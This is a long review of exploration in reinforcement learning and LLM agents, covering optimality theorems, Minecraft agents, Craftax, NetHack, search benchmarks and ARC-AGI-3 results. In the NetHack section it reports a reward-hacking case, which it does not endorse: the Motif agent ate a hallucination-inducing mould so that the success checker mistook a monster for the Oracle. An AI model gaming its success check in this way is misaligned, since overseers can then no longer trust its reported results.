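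Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic agent can be strongly optimal in all deterministic computable environments, whatever computable discounting is used. Suppose that in one environment the first action gives a reward of 0.5 and the second gives nothing. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop taking the second action many times in a row. In another environment, a long enough run of the second action would lead to a reward of 1 per step, but the agent can't tell the two environments apart because it never tries a run that long.

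Known ways around the problem add exploration that the agent's own expected reward doesn't justify. One source of this exploration is the knowledge-seeking agent, which Orseau and colleagues designed to maximise only expected information gain, so it has curiosity as a final value by construction. BayesExp, a weakly optimal agent, pursues reward most of the time but acts like a knowledge-seeking agent for a while whenever its expected information gain exceeds a slowly falling threshold. Inq explores at random, with a probability that depends on the expected information gain, and Cohen and colleagues report that it is strongly optimal with ordinary discounting.

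These agents explore less and less because, with a suitable prior, they have only a finite amount of information to gain. Posterior sampling (Thompson sampling) is also weakly optimal, and it doesn't need a reward for information. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding it to AIXI to remedy bad priors.

The guarantee has a serious drawback where mistakes are permanent. Cohen and colleagues prove that a strongly optimal agent must try everything. Suppose the agent has tried a course of action 1,000 times from some recurring situation without success. In one computable environment that fits all its experience so far, the 1,001st attempt brings the highest possible reward forever. An agent that never makes this attempt would fail in that environment, so a strongly optimal agent can never stop trying.

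If one of those courses of action has at least a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 5,000 attempts is below 1%, and it falls towards zero with further attempts. The theorem is that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible to the agent. So the agent is either destroyed or eventually loses the ability to cause its own destruction, a loss Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. The proof assumes that the agent can't get near-maximal reward forever in the real environment. A slightly weaker version of the theorem holds for weakly optimal agents.

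The definition of optimality doesn't penalise an agent for falling into a trap. Once inside, the agent is judged against the best policy available there, and every policy may do equally badly. Leike and Hutter add that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

The theorem applies to agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. A person who knows some physics doesn't need to test whether jumping off a roof leads to flight. Prior knowledge makes many dangerous experiments unnecessary, but the agent then depends again on a prior that might be wrong. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when it judges the risk too high. They propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by handing control to a trusted mentor and explores more often when it expects to learn more. In the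 long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and stops needing help, but someone has to supply a mentor who avoids the traps.

### When the world keeps changing

In a fixed world, one pull of the unknown lever settles the matter, and further information about it is worth nothing. Now suppose that before each pull there is a 1% chance that the lever is reset, again with a 0.3 chance of paying 1 and a 0.7 chance of paying 0. After the agent sees it pay nothing, the probability that it has started to pay rises with every pull of the safe lever:

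p(k) = 0.3·(1 − 0.99^(k+1))

Here k is the number of safe pulls since the failed attempt. The best long-run policy is to make 26 safe pulls after a failed attempt and then try the unknown lever again. If it gives a reward, the agent stays with it until the rewards stop. This policy earns an average of about 0.62 per pull, compared with 0.5 for an agent that never goes back. The agent keeps checking the unknown lever for as long as it runs, with no exploration bonus.

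This is the best case for planning in an open world, but it depends on how fast the world changes. If the chance of a reset is above 3/7, or about 43%, what the agent learns goes out of date too quickly for the lever ever to be worth trying. The agent must also expect change to continue. If it believed the unknown lever was fixed, it would give up after a single failure. In the example from Cohen and colleagues, the second action could start giving reward at any time, but the agent still gave up because its prior made a late start very unlikely.

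Rentschler and Roberts (2025) provide some experimental evidence in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to choose among three levers, using only the task reward. Each lever's chance of giving a reward stayed the same for a block of episodes and then changed. The table shows the reward earned per block, scaled so that choosing at random scores 0 and an agent that knows the odds scores 1.

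| Average block length | Trained model | Thompson sampling | ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 episodes | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 10 episodes | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 3 episodes | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 1 episode | 0.04 | −0.07 | −0.08 |

The model did better the longer its discoveries stayed useful. When the odds changed after one episode on average, it did no better than chance, within the margin of error, but even a perfect planner could have gained little there. Memory also mattered, since a version that could see only the last 32 tokens of its experience did no better than chance.

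It is less clear that the model had learned to value information. When Rentschler and Roberts trained it to consider only the current episode's reward, it did about as well with the levers, even though this training didn't reward exploring for the sake of later episodes. They suggest that the model's outputs vary with its experience, much as in Thompson sampling, but they haven't established this. On a grid with holes and a goal, considering later episodes did help, raising the score from 0.41 to 0.67.

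The trained model explored without a bonus, but its training data came from actions chosen uniformly at random. Random data was enough for three levers and a small grid. In Montezuma's Revenge, data collected this way would contain almost no rewards to learn from.

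## Do human data, world models and broad training remove the need?

In a large game world, random play reaches only the easiest rewards. Agents have reached distant rewards without an exploration bonus by using a learned world model, learning from recordings of people playing, or training on many tasks. In each case, what the agent could achieve also depended on other things its designers supplied.

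### A world model and twelve milestones

*Minecraft* is a video game set in an endless 3-D world of blocks, and each new game generates a different world. An experienced player takes about 20 minutes to get a diamond. The player has to cut wood, build a crafting table, make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, make a stone pickaxe to mine iron ore, smelt the ore in a furnace, and make an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds deep underground.

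DreamerV3, an agent from Google DeepMind, learned to do this without human data. According to Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, it was to their knowledge the first to do so from scratch. It has three neural networks that train together:

1. The world model learns from stored experience to predict what follows each action, including the reward and whether the episode ends.
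2. The actor chooses actions. It practises inside the world model, on imagined sequences of 16 steps.
3. The critic estimates the reward that would follow after an imagined sequence ends.

The world model learns from everything the agent sees, whether or not it brings a reward. But unlike the policy in Plan2Explore, the actor gets no reward for improving the world model or for reaching places where the model predicts poorly.

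Each imagined sequence covers less than a second of play, since it lasts 16 steps and the agent acts 20 times a second. The critic estimates rewards beyond those steps, but a discount factor of 0.997 per step reduces a reward one minute away to about 3% of its value. A diamond 20 minutes away therefore adds almost nothing to the estimate when the agent is at its first tree.

The agent could learn the first steps anyway because it earned rewards along the way. In each episode, it received a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each of 12 items, starting with a log and ending with the diamond. The combination lock with 20 positions shows how much such milestones can help. If every right press gives a reward of 1, the agent can learn each right button the first time it presses it. On average it fails once at each position, so it opens the lock on about its 21st attempt, compared with about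 a million attempts if only the last press gives a reward. The milestones in *Minecraft* are much further apart than one press, but the agent still only needs enough luck to get from one to the next.

Some of that luck came from randomness in the actor's choices. Training maximises

(expected return)/max(1, S) + η·H

where S is the spread between high and low returns, H is the entropy of the actor's choice of action, and η is 0.0003. The entropy term favours varied actions. When the agent rarely finds a reward, the first term hardly distinguishes one action from another, so the second keeps the actions varied. The designers also made 1% of the actor's choices uniformly random, which comes to about 360 actions in a full episode of 36,000 steps. None of this randomness depends on what the agent has already tried, so it is the undirected kind that fails in a long lock without milestones.

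The 2023 preprint of *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues) describes ten training runs of DreamerV3, each lasting 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. Every run found at least one diamond, but by the end of training the agent was finding one in only 0.4% of episodes. Three other learning agents, PPO, Rainbow and IMPALA, received the same milestone rewards but never found a diamond. DreamerV3 averaged 9.1 points per episode, and the best of the other three averaged 7.1. This is good evidence that DreamerV3 learned more from the rewards it found. But because every agent received milestone rewards, the experiment doesn't show that a world model could find diamonds if the diamond were the only reward.

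The designers also made the controls easier. They let the agent craft an item with a single action and changed how blocks break so that an agent acting partly at random would not have to hold a key down for a long time.

In Atari games without such milestones, the same agent did much worse. It scored 1,852 on Montezuma's Revenge and 0 on Pitfall!, both well below the average human, so learning a world model did not replace directed exploration in those games.

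### Letting people do the exploring

OpenAI's Video PreTraining (VPT, 2022) used a different method to obtain diamonds. Contractors played *Minecraft* for about 2,500 hours while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements. OpenAI trained a model on these recordings to infer a player's actions from video, then used it to label 270,000 hours of *Minecraft* videos from the web. An agent then learned to imitate the players. With imitation alone, the agent occasionally made a wooden pickaxe. It began to obtain diamonds only after 194,000 hours, or about 22 years, of reinforcement learning in the game.

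Dreamer 4 uses only recorded play. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of the contractors' games and never let it act in the game itself during training. The training has three stages:

1. A world model learns to predict the next video frame from earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. The agent learns to imitate the players and to predict when they complete any of 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a furnace.
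3. The agent practises these tasks inside the world model. It receives the predicted rewards, and a penalty keeps its behaviour close to the imitation it started from.

The last stage lets the agent improve on the recordings by trying different actions in imagination. The table shows how often several agents obtained three of the items in 1,000 test games of 60 minutes each. None of the agents had practised in the game.

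| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, imitation only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation from scratch | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Imitation, starting from the language model Gemma 3 | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Imitation, starting from the world model | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
| The same, without task instructions | 38.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Dreamer 4 | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

Practice in imagination raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29.0%. It also produced the only diamonds, in seven of the 1,000 games. DreamerV3's rate of 0.4% is not directly comparable, because Dreamer 4 had to use an ordinary mouse and keyboard and its games lasted twice as long.

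Here, people's knowledge of the game replaced the exploration reward. The contractors already knew which materials to collect and where to look for them. The researchers then divided the route to a diamond into tasks, and during the tests they gave the agent a fixed list of 25 instructions, such as mining three pieces of iron ore and crafting an iron pickaxe. Without task instructions, the imitation agent's success rate for iron pickaxes fell from 16.9% to 0.1%. People therefore also did much of the planning. Hafner and colleagues list discovering such goals automatically as a direction for future work.

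An agent also can't use imagination to learn about a part of the world that is missing from its data. The researchers tested this with the Nether, an underworld of lava and red blocks that looks nothing like the game's ordinary world. A world model trained without video of the Nether predicted it poorly. When they added video from the Nether and the game's other special region, but no record of the players' actions there, the model gained 76% to 80% of the benefit of having all the action records. So the agent may not need a record of what people did in a place, but someone still has to have gone there. Video of people walking through the storeroom might be enough for the delivery robot to practise the route, but it wouldn't show what is behind a door that nobody has opened.

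A half-trained robot can damage itself or hurt people while exploring. Learning from recorded play avoids this risk during training, so human data is a good substitute for an exploration reward where people have already done the task many times, but it offers much less for a task that nobody has yet solved.

### Learning to explore across many tasks

An agent can also learn to explore as it learns any other behaviour that brings reward. In meta-reinforcement learning, it trains on many related tasks, with several episodes at each. Its network receives its past observations, actions and rewards, so it can change its behaviour within a task without changing its weights. RL², an early method of this kind, used a recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step. Training adjusts the weights to increase the total task reward, so if exploring early helps the agent earn more later, training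 can make it explore. DeepMind's AdA agent later applied the approach to a large collection of 3-D game tasks.

*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an early experiment with a set of levers whose payoffs depended on one another. The trained agent used its first, unrewarded pull to gather information, then exploited what it had learned for the rest of the task. This was the best strategy for that family of tasks, and the agent learned it from the task reward.

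Rentschler and Roberts hypothesised that exploration can emerge from task reward alone under three conditions:

1. The environment has recurring structure, so that what the agent learns early is still true later.
2. The agent has enough memory to use its earlier experience.
3. Training assigns credit over a long enough period to connect an exploratory action with the rewards it makes possible in later episodes.

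Their tests support the first two. The amount of memory an agent needs also depends on the task, as the next table shows. The scale again runs from 0 for an agent that chooses at random to 1 for one that already has the answer.

| Memory, in tokens | Three levers | Grid with holes and a goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 256 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| 128 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| 64 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

Episodes on the grid fill the memory much sooner than episodes with the levers, because each one takes many steps instead of a single choice. An open world would require far more memory. The third condition helped on the grid but wasn't needed for the levers.

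Even with all three conditions in place, the agent explored the grid unreliably. It tended to visit many cells in early episodes and then concentrate on routes to the goal, but in some trials it never found the goal, and it wasted many steps walking into walls. In other trials it reached the goal early by chance and stopped exploring. Rentschler and Roberts acknowledge that their conditions may not be sufficient and that the results may not carry over to more complex tasks.

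Training on total reward is also difficult when exploring lowers immediate reward. Suppose the agent has ten pulls to divide between the two levers from the planning example. The safe lever gives a reward of 0.5 per pull, and there is a 0.3 chance that the unknown lever gives 1 on every pull. Early in training, the agent may try the unknown lever before it has learned to act on the result.

| Behaviour over ten pulls | Expected reward |
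|---|---|
| Use only the safe lever | 5.00 |
| Try the unknown lever once, then ignore the result | 4.80 |
| Try it once, then use the better lever | 6.15 |

Trying the unknown lever lowers the agent's reward until it has learned to use what the trial reveals. Training may stop it from trying the lever before then, in which case it never sees the results it needs to learn from. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*. Norman (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, found that leading methods got stuck in this way when exploring meant giving up early reward.

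Both papers solve the problem by training exploration separately. Norman's method learns one policy that only explores and another that only exploits. Liu and colleagues' method identifies which information the task requires, then trains the agent to obtain only that information. It did substantially better than existing methods on tasks such as navigating a 3-D environment with sparse rewards. Broad training can therefore replace a hand-made novelty bonus, but these results suggest that a separate objective for exploring is still useful when exploring means giving up reward.

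### Craftax: more play and standard bonuses

Craftax is a 2-D survival game that combines ideas from *Minecraft* and the dungeon game *NetHack*. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024, *Craftax*) designed it to run fast enough for an agent to take a billion steps in about an hour on one graphics processor, which would take a human player more than six years of continuous play. The game generates nine new floors for each episode, connected by ladders, with different creatures and dangers. The effect of each potion colour also changes every episode, so the agent has to test the potions again each time.

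The game gives a reward for each of 65 achievements, such as making a pickaxe or defeating a certain monster. At first every achievement was worth 1, but agents that entered the dungeon usually died quickly and learned to avoid it. The designers therefore made harder achievements worth 3, 5 or 8.

On a simpler version with 22 achievements, PPO reached about 90% of the maximum reward after a billion steps, without a curiosity reward. On the full game, Matthews and colleagues compared PPO with a version that had a memory and with three curiosity methods, RND, ICM and E3B. E3B rewards an agent for seeing situations unlike those it has already seen in the same episode. Over ten runs each, none of the curiosity methods improved the total reward, and E3B significantly reduced it. The agent with memory did best, because it entered the first dungeon more often. But no agent made progress on the two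 hardest groups of achievements, and training for ten billion steps barely helped.

Matthews and colleagues suspect that the agents already got enough rewards from the achievements to learn from, and that the bonuses may have distracted them. This would explain why curiosity didn't help with the easier achievements, but not why every agent stalled at the harder ones. An agent in the dungeon has to find new things and survive long enough to use them, so we can't tell from the results whether the agents failed to explore or failed to learn how to fight. E3B did change what the agents discovered. Agents trained with it were the best at growing and eating a plant, an achievement that the agent with memory ignored entirely.

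More recent evidence is mixed. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) tested RePPO, a modified PPO that explores without any bonus. After a billion steps in Craftax, RePPO was competitive with versions of PPO and RND that had bonuses, and it beat PPO without them. RND did worse when the researchers removed its reward for varied actions, so its novelty bonus did not replace the randomness which that reward encourages.

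Curiosity seems to help more when the agent has little data. *Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* (2025) presents Simulus, a world-model agent that learns efficiently from limited experience in Atari games, robot control and Craftax, and reports that intrinsic motivation significantly improved its performance. A designer whose agent can take only a few steps may still want intrinsic motivation, even if a fast simulator might make it unnecessary.

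### NetHack: a world that ends at the first fatal mistake

In *NetHack*, the player descends through about fifty dungeon floors to find an amulet and escape with it. The floors are different in every game, and death is permanent. People often need years of practice to win for the first time, even with guides. Matthews and colleagues wrote in 2024 that learning agents and hand-written programs had failed to complete the game. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still described the full game as beyond modern reinforcement learning, but it cited a 2020 paper for this.

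Even exploring one floor properly requires some knowledge. The agent may have to search for hidden doors, kick open locked ones, and eat before it starves. In the usual set-up, the agent eats by selecting the eat command and then pressing the key for a particular item, but that key is often missing from its list of actions. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) therefore has the program pick an available item at random whenever the agent decides to eat, which lets the agent live longer without having to discover how the menu works.

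The reward is usually the change in the game's score. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) explains that researchers also use a separate measure of progress, based on human games, because players may go back to earlier floors or enter side dungeons. A rising score gives the agent frequent feedback, much like the achievements in Craftax, but no information about how to win.

Human knowledge can supply a more informative reward. Klissarov and colleagues used a language model's judgements about what looks like progress in *NetHack* to train a reward model, and trained agents on its rewards. They tested this method, Motif, on reaching a character called the Oracle, which earlier agents had often failed to do. The success rate was 40%, but *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the agent achieved this by eating a yellow mould that caused hallucinations, which made monsters on the screen keep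 changing their appearance. When a monster next to the agent happened to look like the Oracle, the program that checked for success counted the task as complete.

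## Do large language model agents explore without being rewarded for it?

Developers train a large language model to predict text in a vast collection of human writing, then usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model becomes an agent when a program carries out the actions it writes and adds the results to its input. Its weights normally stay fixed while it works, so it can learn about a new environment only from that input.

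Large language model agents are the strongest test of the idea that broad training makes an exploration reward unnecessary. They start with knowledge that the Atari agents lacked, such as the fact that keys open doors, and their training text includes many accounts of people investigating things. The developers of the leading models have not disclosed any built-in curiosity reward. If the models explore well without one, knowledge and training on tasks may be enough.

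### Searching for a hidden solution

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on three search tasks with a fixed number of queries. Each query revealed one score, and a model's result was the best score it found. All three tasks contained traps, mediocre solutions that were easy to find early.

In HillSearch, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve by naming numbers between 0 and 10. The curve has seven low hills and one narrow peak at least four times as high. In TreeSearch, the model explores a branching network of 772 points and can query only points next to ones it has already explored. Some branches are traps that offer good rewards at first and then barely improve, while the rewards on good branches start low and keep rising.

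In MaxSatSearch, the model sets 15 variables to true or false and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of these are copies of one condition, which holds only when four particular variables all have the right values. A random guess gets all four right one time in 16, and the model can't learn anything about them from the score until it does.

For comparison, the researchers wrote a heuristic of a few lines for each task. The HillSearch heuristic uses 80% of its queries on points spread across the whole range and the rest close to the best point so far. The TreeSearch heuristic picks points at random but favours those next to high rewards. The MaxSatSearch heuristic guesses at random for half of its queries, then changes one variable at a time in its best guess. The table shows average scores with 36 queries, where 1 is the best possible.

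| Agent | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, a small open model | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Simple heuristic | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

On all three tasks, the heuristics beat all ten model configurations tested. A larger model helped in MaxSatSearch, but in TreeSearch the small Qwen3-4B did better than GPT-5. JafariRaviz and colleagues found that another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, settled too early in its failed runs. It kept querying points around a low hill, followed a trap branch to its end, or changed only a few variables at a time.

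GPT-5 met the repeated condition in MaxSatSearch in at least half of its runs. Its average score was 0.68, and an agent that never meets the condition can score at most 40 out of 120, or 0.33. But extra queries helped GPT-5 less than they should have. With 48 queries instead of 36, its score rose from 0.58 to 0.63 in TreeSearch and fell from 0.85 to 0.72 in HillSearch.

GPT-5 ran only at its minimal reasoning setting, so these results may understate its ability. Three smaller models also ran in reasoning mode, with mixed results. GPT-5 nano improved from 0.41 to 0.48 in HillSearch, while GPT-5 mini got worse. The heuristics also had an advantage because the same people wrote them and designed the traps. The table covers only one version of each task, with at least 40 runs per model, but tests on 50 versions showed the same general pattern.

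### Starting again

JafariRaviz and colleagues then split the same number of queries among several separate runs and kept the best result. This usually improved the score, although in theory it should not, because a single run could make all the same queries and also learn from them as it went. With 48 queries in TreeSearch, GPT-5 scored 0.63 in a single run and 0.94 when the queries were split among four. A few scores fell, such as GPT-5's in MaxSatSearch, which dropped from 0.78 to 0.76 with four runs.

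If q(x) is the chance of success with a share x of the queries, then splitting them into p runs helps when

1 − (1 − q(x/p))^p > q(x)

Suppose a full-length run succeeds 20% of the time and a run a quarter as long succeeds 10% of the time. The probability that at least one of four short runs succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Splitting helps here because most of the extra queries in a long run are wasted. If the long run succeeded 95% of the time and the short one half as often, at least one of four short runs would succeed only 92% of the time.

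Summaries also helped Qwen2.5-7B, the only model tested with them. Every few queries, a program replaced the model's full history with a summary of its best results and what it hadn't yet explored. With six summaries in 48 queries, its HillSearch score rose from 0.33 to 0.62. The summaries contained no new information about the hidden curve, so part of the model's difficulty was in using what it had already seen. Neither remedy involved further training or an exploration reward, although both relied on the surrounding program to do some of the work of exploring.

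### What training on tasks teaches

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured exploration separately from success at a task. They placed agents in three text-based worlds (a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game) and told them to gather as much useful information as they could in up to 100 steps. For each world, they had a list of checkpoints, such as places to reach, objects to find and things the agent could do with them. Coverage is the share of these checkpoints that the agent discovers:

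coverage = checkpoints discovered / all checkpoints

To test whether the discoveries were useful, Ye and colleagues gave each explorer's findings to the same agent, Qwen3-4B, before it attempted a task. The table shows averages over the three worlds.

| Explorer | Coverage | Change in Qwen3-4B's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B after task training | 12.6% | −1.2 points |
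| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B after task training | 18.8% | −0.8 points |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 points |

Reinforcement learning on tasks made both small models explore less. Qwen2.5-7B used an average of 63 of its 100 steps in the science world before this training and only 7 afterwards. Training that rewards only finished tasks gives an agent no reason to look around once it has a routine that works, and it may then explore little even when asked to. The small models' sketchy findings did more harm than good.

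Claude Opus 4.5 discovered nearly 90% of the checkpoints, so not all language models explore poorly. It also used almost all of its steps in two of the three worlds. But its training is not public, and the researchers told it to explore. The result shows that it could investigate thoroughly when asked, but not that it would choose to investigate when a task required it.

Ye and colleagues next rewarded exploration directly. Their training method, GRPO, has the model make several attempts in the same situation and scores each attempt relative to the others:

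A = (R − average R)/(spread of R)

Here R is the reward for one attempt, and training makes attempts with a positive A more likely. R was the coverage in exploration rounds, and 1 for success or 0 for failure in task rounds. The combined method used five task attempts for every exploration attempt. The next table gives Qwen3-4B's average success rate on tasks when it started the task immediately and when it first explored and wrote itself a summary.

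| Training reward | Starting at once | Exploring first |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Coverage only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Tasks and coverage | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, scoring 67.4% with task training alone and 73.1% with the combination when it explored first. Qwen3-4B kept more than half of its gain over task training without a separate exploration phase. In failed runs, agents trained only on tasks repeated an action 63% of the time and never recovered from an error, while agents trained with the coverage reward repeated an action 25% of the time and recovered from 20% of their errors. Agents trained with the coverage reward also coped better when the researchers moved objects or changed what an action required.

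This is good evidence that small models benefit from an exploration reward, but coverage is an unusual one because the agent cannot calculate it from its own experience. It depends on a list of facts about the world that someone prepared in advance, so it is not an intrinsic reward by the strict definition. It is closer to the milestones that led DreamerV3 to a diamond in *Minecraft*. After training, though, the agent can explore a new world without a list.

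### Finishing a task without learning the layout

An agent might also learn about its surroundings while working on tasks. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* with a method called Task-to-Quiz. The agents first carried out tasks in text games with up to 20 rooms. The researchers chose tasks that together would lead an agent past nearly everything it could reach. They then asked the agents where objects were, how the rooms connected, which key fitted which lock, and whether things were open or locked.

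GPT-5.1 completed 69% of the tasks and answered 50% of the questions correctly, while Qwen3-32B completed only 34% of the tasks but answered 59% of the questions correctly. Task success was therefore a poor guide to what an agent knew. GPT-5.1 did worst on questions about hidden properties, answering 36% correctly. An agent usually has to test for these itself, for example by trying to open a box to see whether it is locked. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents' low tendency to explore actively is a major bottleneck.

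The quiz measures exploration only indirectly. If an agent never went where it could have learned the answer, the program marks the question as unanswerable for that agent, to avoid penalising it for something it couldn't have seen. An agent that explored little could therefore get some questions right by recognising that it didn't know. An agent that explored well would also score lower if it failed to remember or combine its earlier observations.

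Leaving a box closed is not always a mistake. An agent sent to fetch an apple from the kitchen loses nothing by ignoring a box in the bedroom unless a later task involves it. The agents in this test had no incentive to explore for the quiz, because they received no reward for it while they were acting.

### Bonuses for unusual answers

Developers also use reinforcement learning to teach language models mathematics and other subjects in which a program can check the final answer. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so rewards are sparse on difficult problems. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and makes eight attempts, all eight fail with probability 0.99⁸, or 92%. All eight attempts then receive the same reward, so GRPO has no better attempt to reinforce.

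Several recent methods add an exploration bonus. One called CDE uses two measures of unfamiliarity. The first is perplexity, which measures how unlikely the model finds its own answer:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each token, or piece of text, in the answer. If every token had a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.1. If every token had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, so the second answer gets a larger bonus. A string of random words would have a much higher perplexity, so a bonus that grew with perplexity without limit would reward nonsense, much as a reward for surprise favours static.

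CDE's second bonus uses several critics, networks that estimate how much reward an answer will earn. The bonus is larger when their estimates differ more. This is similar to rewarding disagreement between world models, except that the critics predict reward rather than observations.

A method called MERCI instead estimates how often the model has already produced similar reasoning, using pseudo-counts like those in the Atari work. DIVER rewards diversity among the model's answers. Each method's developers report gains over training without the bonus. These gains concern exploration during training, when a model has to try different lines of reasoning to find one that works. A mathematics problem normally contains all the information needed to solve it, so higher scores don't show that the trained model would investigate an unfamiliar building.

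The term "intrinsic reward" can also be misleading in this field. Some methods use it for a reward that increases with the model's confidence in its own answer, which is useful when there is no answer key. This reward is intrinsic by the usual definition because it comes from the model's own outputs. But it would favour the answer with probabilities of 0.9 over the one with probabilities of 0.5, while a perplexity bonus would do the reverse. It encourages the model to become surer of what it already tends to answer, which is close to the opposite of curiosity.

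### Games that come without rules

ARC-AGI-3 tests exploration more directly. The ARC Prize Foundation released this collection of 135 turn-based puzzle games in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, players get no instructions or hints about the goal, so they have to act to find out how a game works and what counts as winning. People with no prior knowledge of the games solved all of them.

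The score for each level depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with a person:

score = (human actions / agent actions)², up to a maximum of 1

An agent that completes a level in 100 actions when a person needs 10 scores only 1%. Every action that changes the state of the game counts, but thinking does not. To score well, the agent has to explore in few actions, so random play and exhaustive search both do badly.

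All the leading models scored below 1% at first. R&D World gives the highest score at release as 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6, while The Decoder's earlier report gives that model 0.25%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* shows that those two later models did no better. It also suggests that too little experimenting was only part of the problem. The models often identified an action's effect correctly but drew the wrong general rule from it, or mistook the game for one from their training data.

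Scores then rose quickly. The standard test set-up, or harness, gives every model the same minimal interface. The right-hand column shows results with a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long histories.

| Model | Standard set-up | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
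| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with its reasoning preserved and at its highest effort setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the release, the foundation had expected that an AI that solved a game might still need far more exploratory actions than a person. Astra also kept notes, in a compact code of its own, on where objects were and what each control did.

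Memory explains part of the earlier failure. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the standard set-up discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action. Without that reasoning, an agent has to work out again what it was testing and why. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got beyond the first level in the official tests. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was preserved. The 38.3% comes from OpenAI's own run, but ARC Prize later tested Astra with and without preserved reasoning and found a similar dependence on memory.

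These results seriously weaken the claim that language models cannot explore. In the January study, a few lines of code outperformed GPT-5. By September, a later model was finding unstated rules and goals in fewer actions than most people need. The earlier findings still hold for the models tested, but they are a poor guide to what the newest models can do.

Open worlds are a harder test. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format, so they do not represent the complexity of the real world. In such a game, there is always something to find, and finding it will help. In an open world, an agent also has to decide which of many questions are worth pursuing and when to stop.

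### Why the cause is unknown

The companies have not published enough about how they trained the models for outsiders to check whether scale and task training produced this ability without an exploration reward.

ARC Prize attributes Claude Opus 5's success on ARC-AGI-3 to stronger reasoning, which lets the model explore and plan more independently. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the possibility that Anthropic, which developed the model after the test's format became public, could have trained it on similar puzzles and rewarded useful exploration. Anthropic has not explained the improvement, and there is no evidence that it trained the model on the test's own games.

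A private collection of puzzle games called Witness offers some evidence for the second explanation. Claude Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, on these games than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Guanghan Ning, who created Witness, thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, but he can't determine from his tests what data Anthropic used.

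Even if a company trained its model on such games, it might not have used a curiosity reward. Rewarding the model for winning many games with different hidden rules could be enough to teach it to investigate first, as in meta-reinforcement learning. The company could also have added a bonus for trying new things or a reward for discovering each rule. Any of these could produce the same behaviour in the finished model, so its scores cannot show which one the company used.

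A controlled experiment would compare two versions of a large model that differ only in whether training rewarded exploration. Ye and colleagues made this comparison with models of about 4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the reward helped both. It is unclear from their results whether the reward would still help a model that already explores as thoroughly as Claude Opus 4.5 did in the same three worlds.

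## Would an advanced agent keep curiosity as an end in itself?

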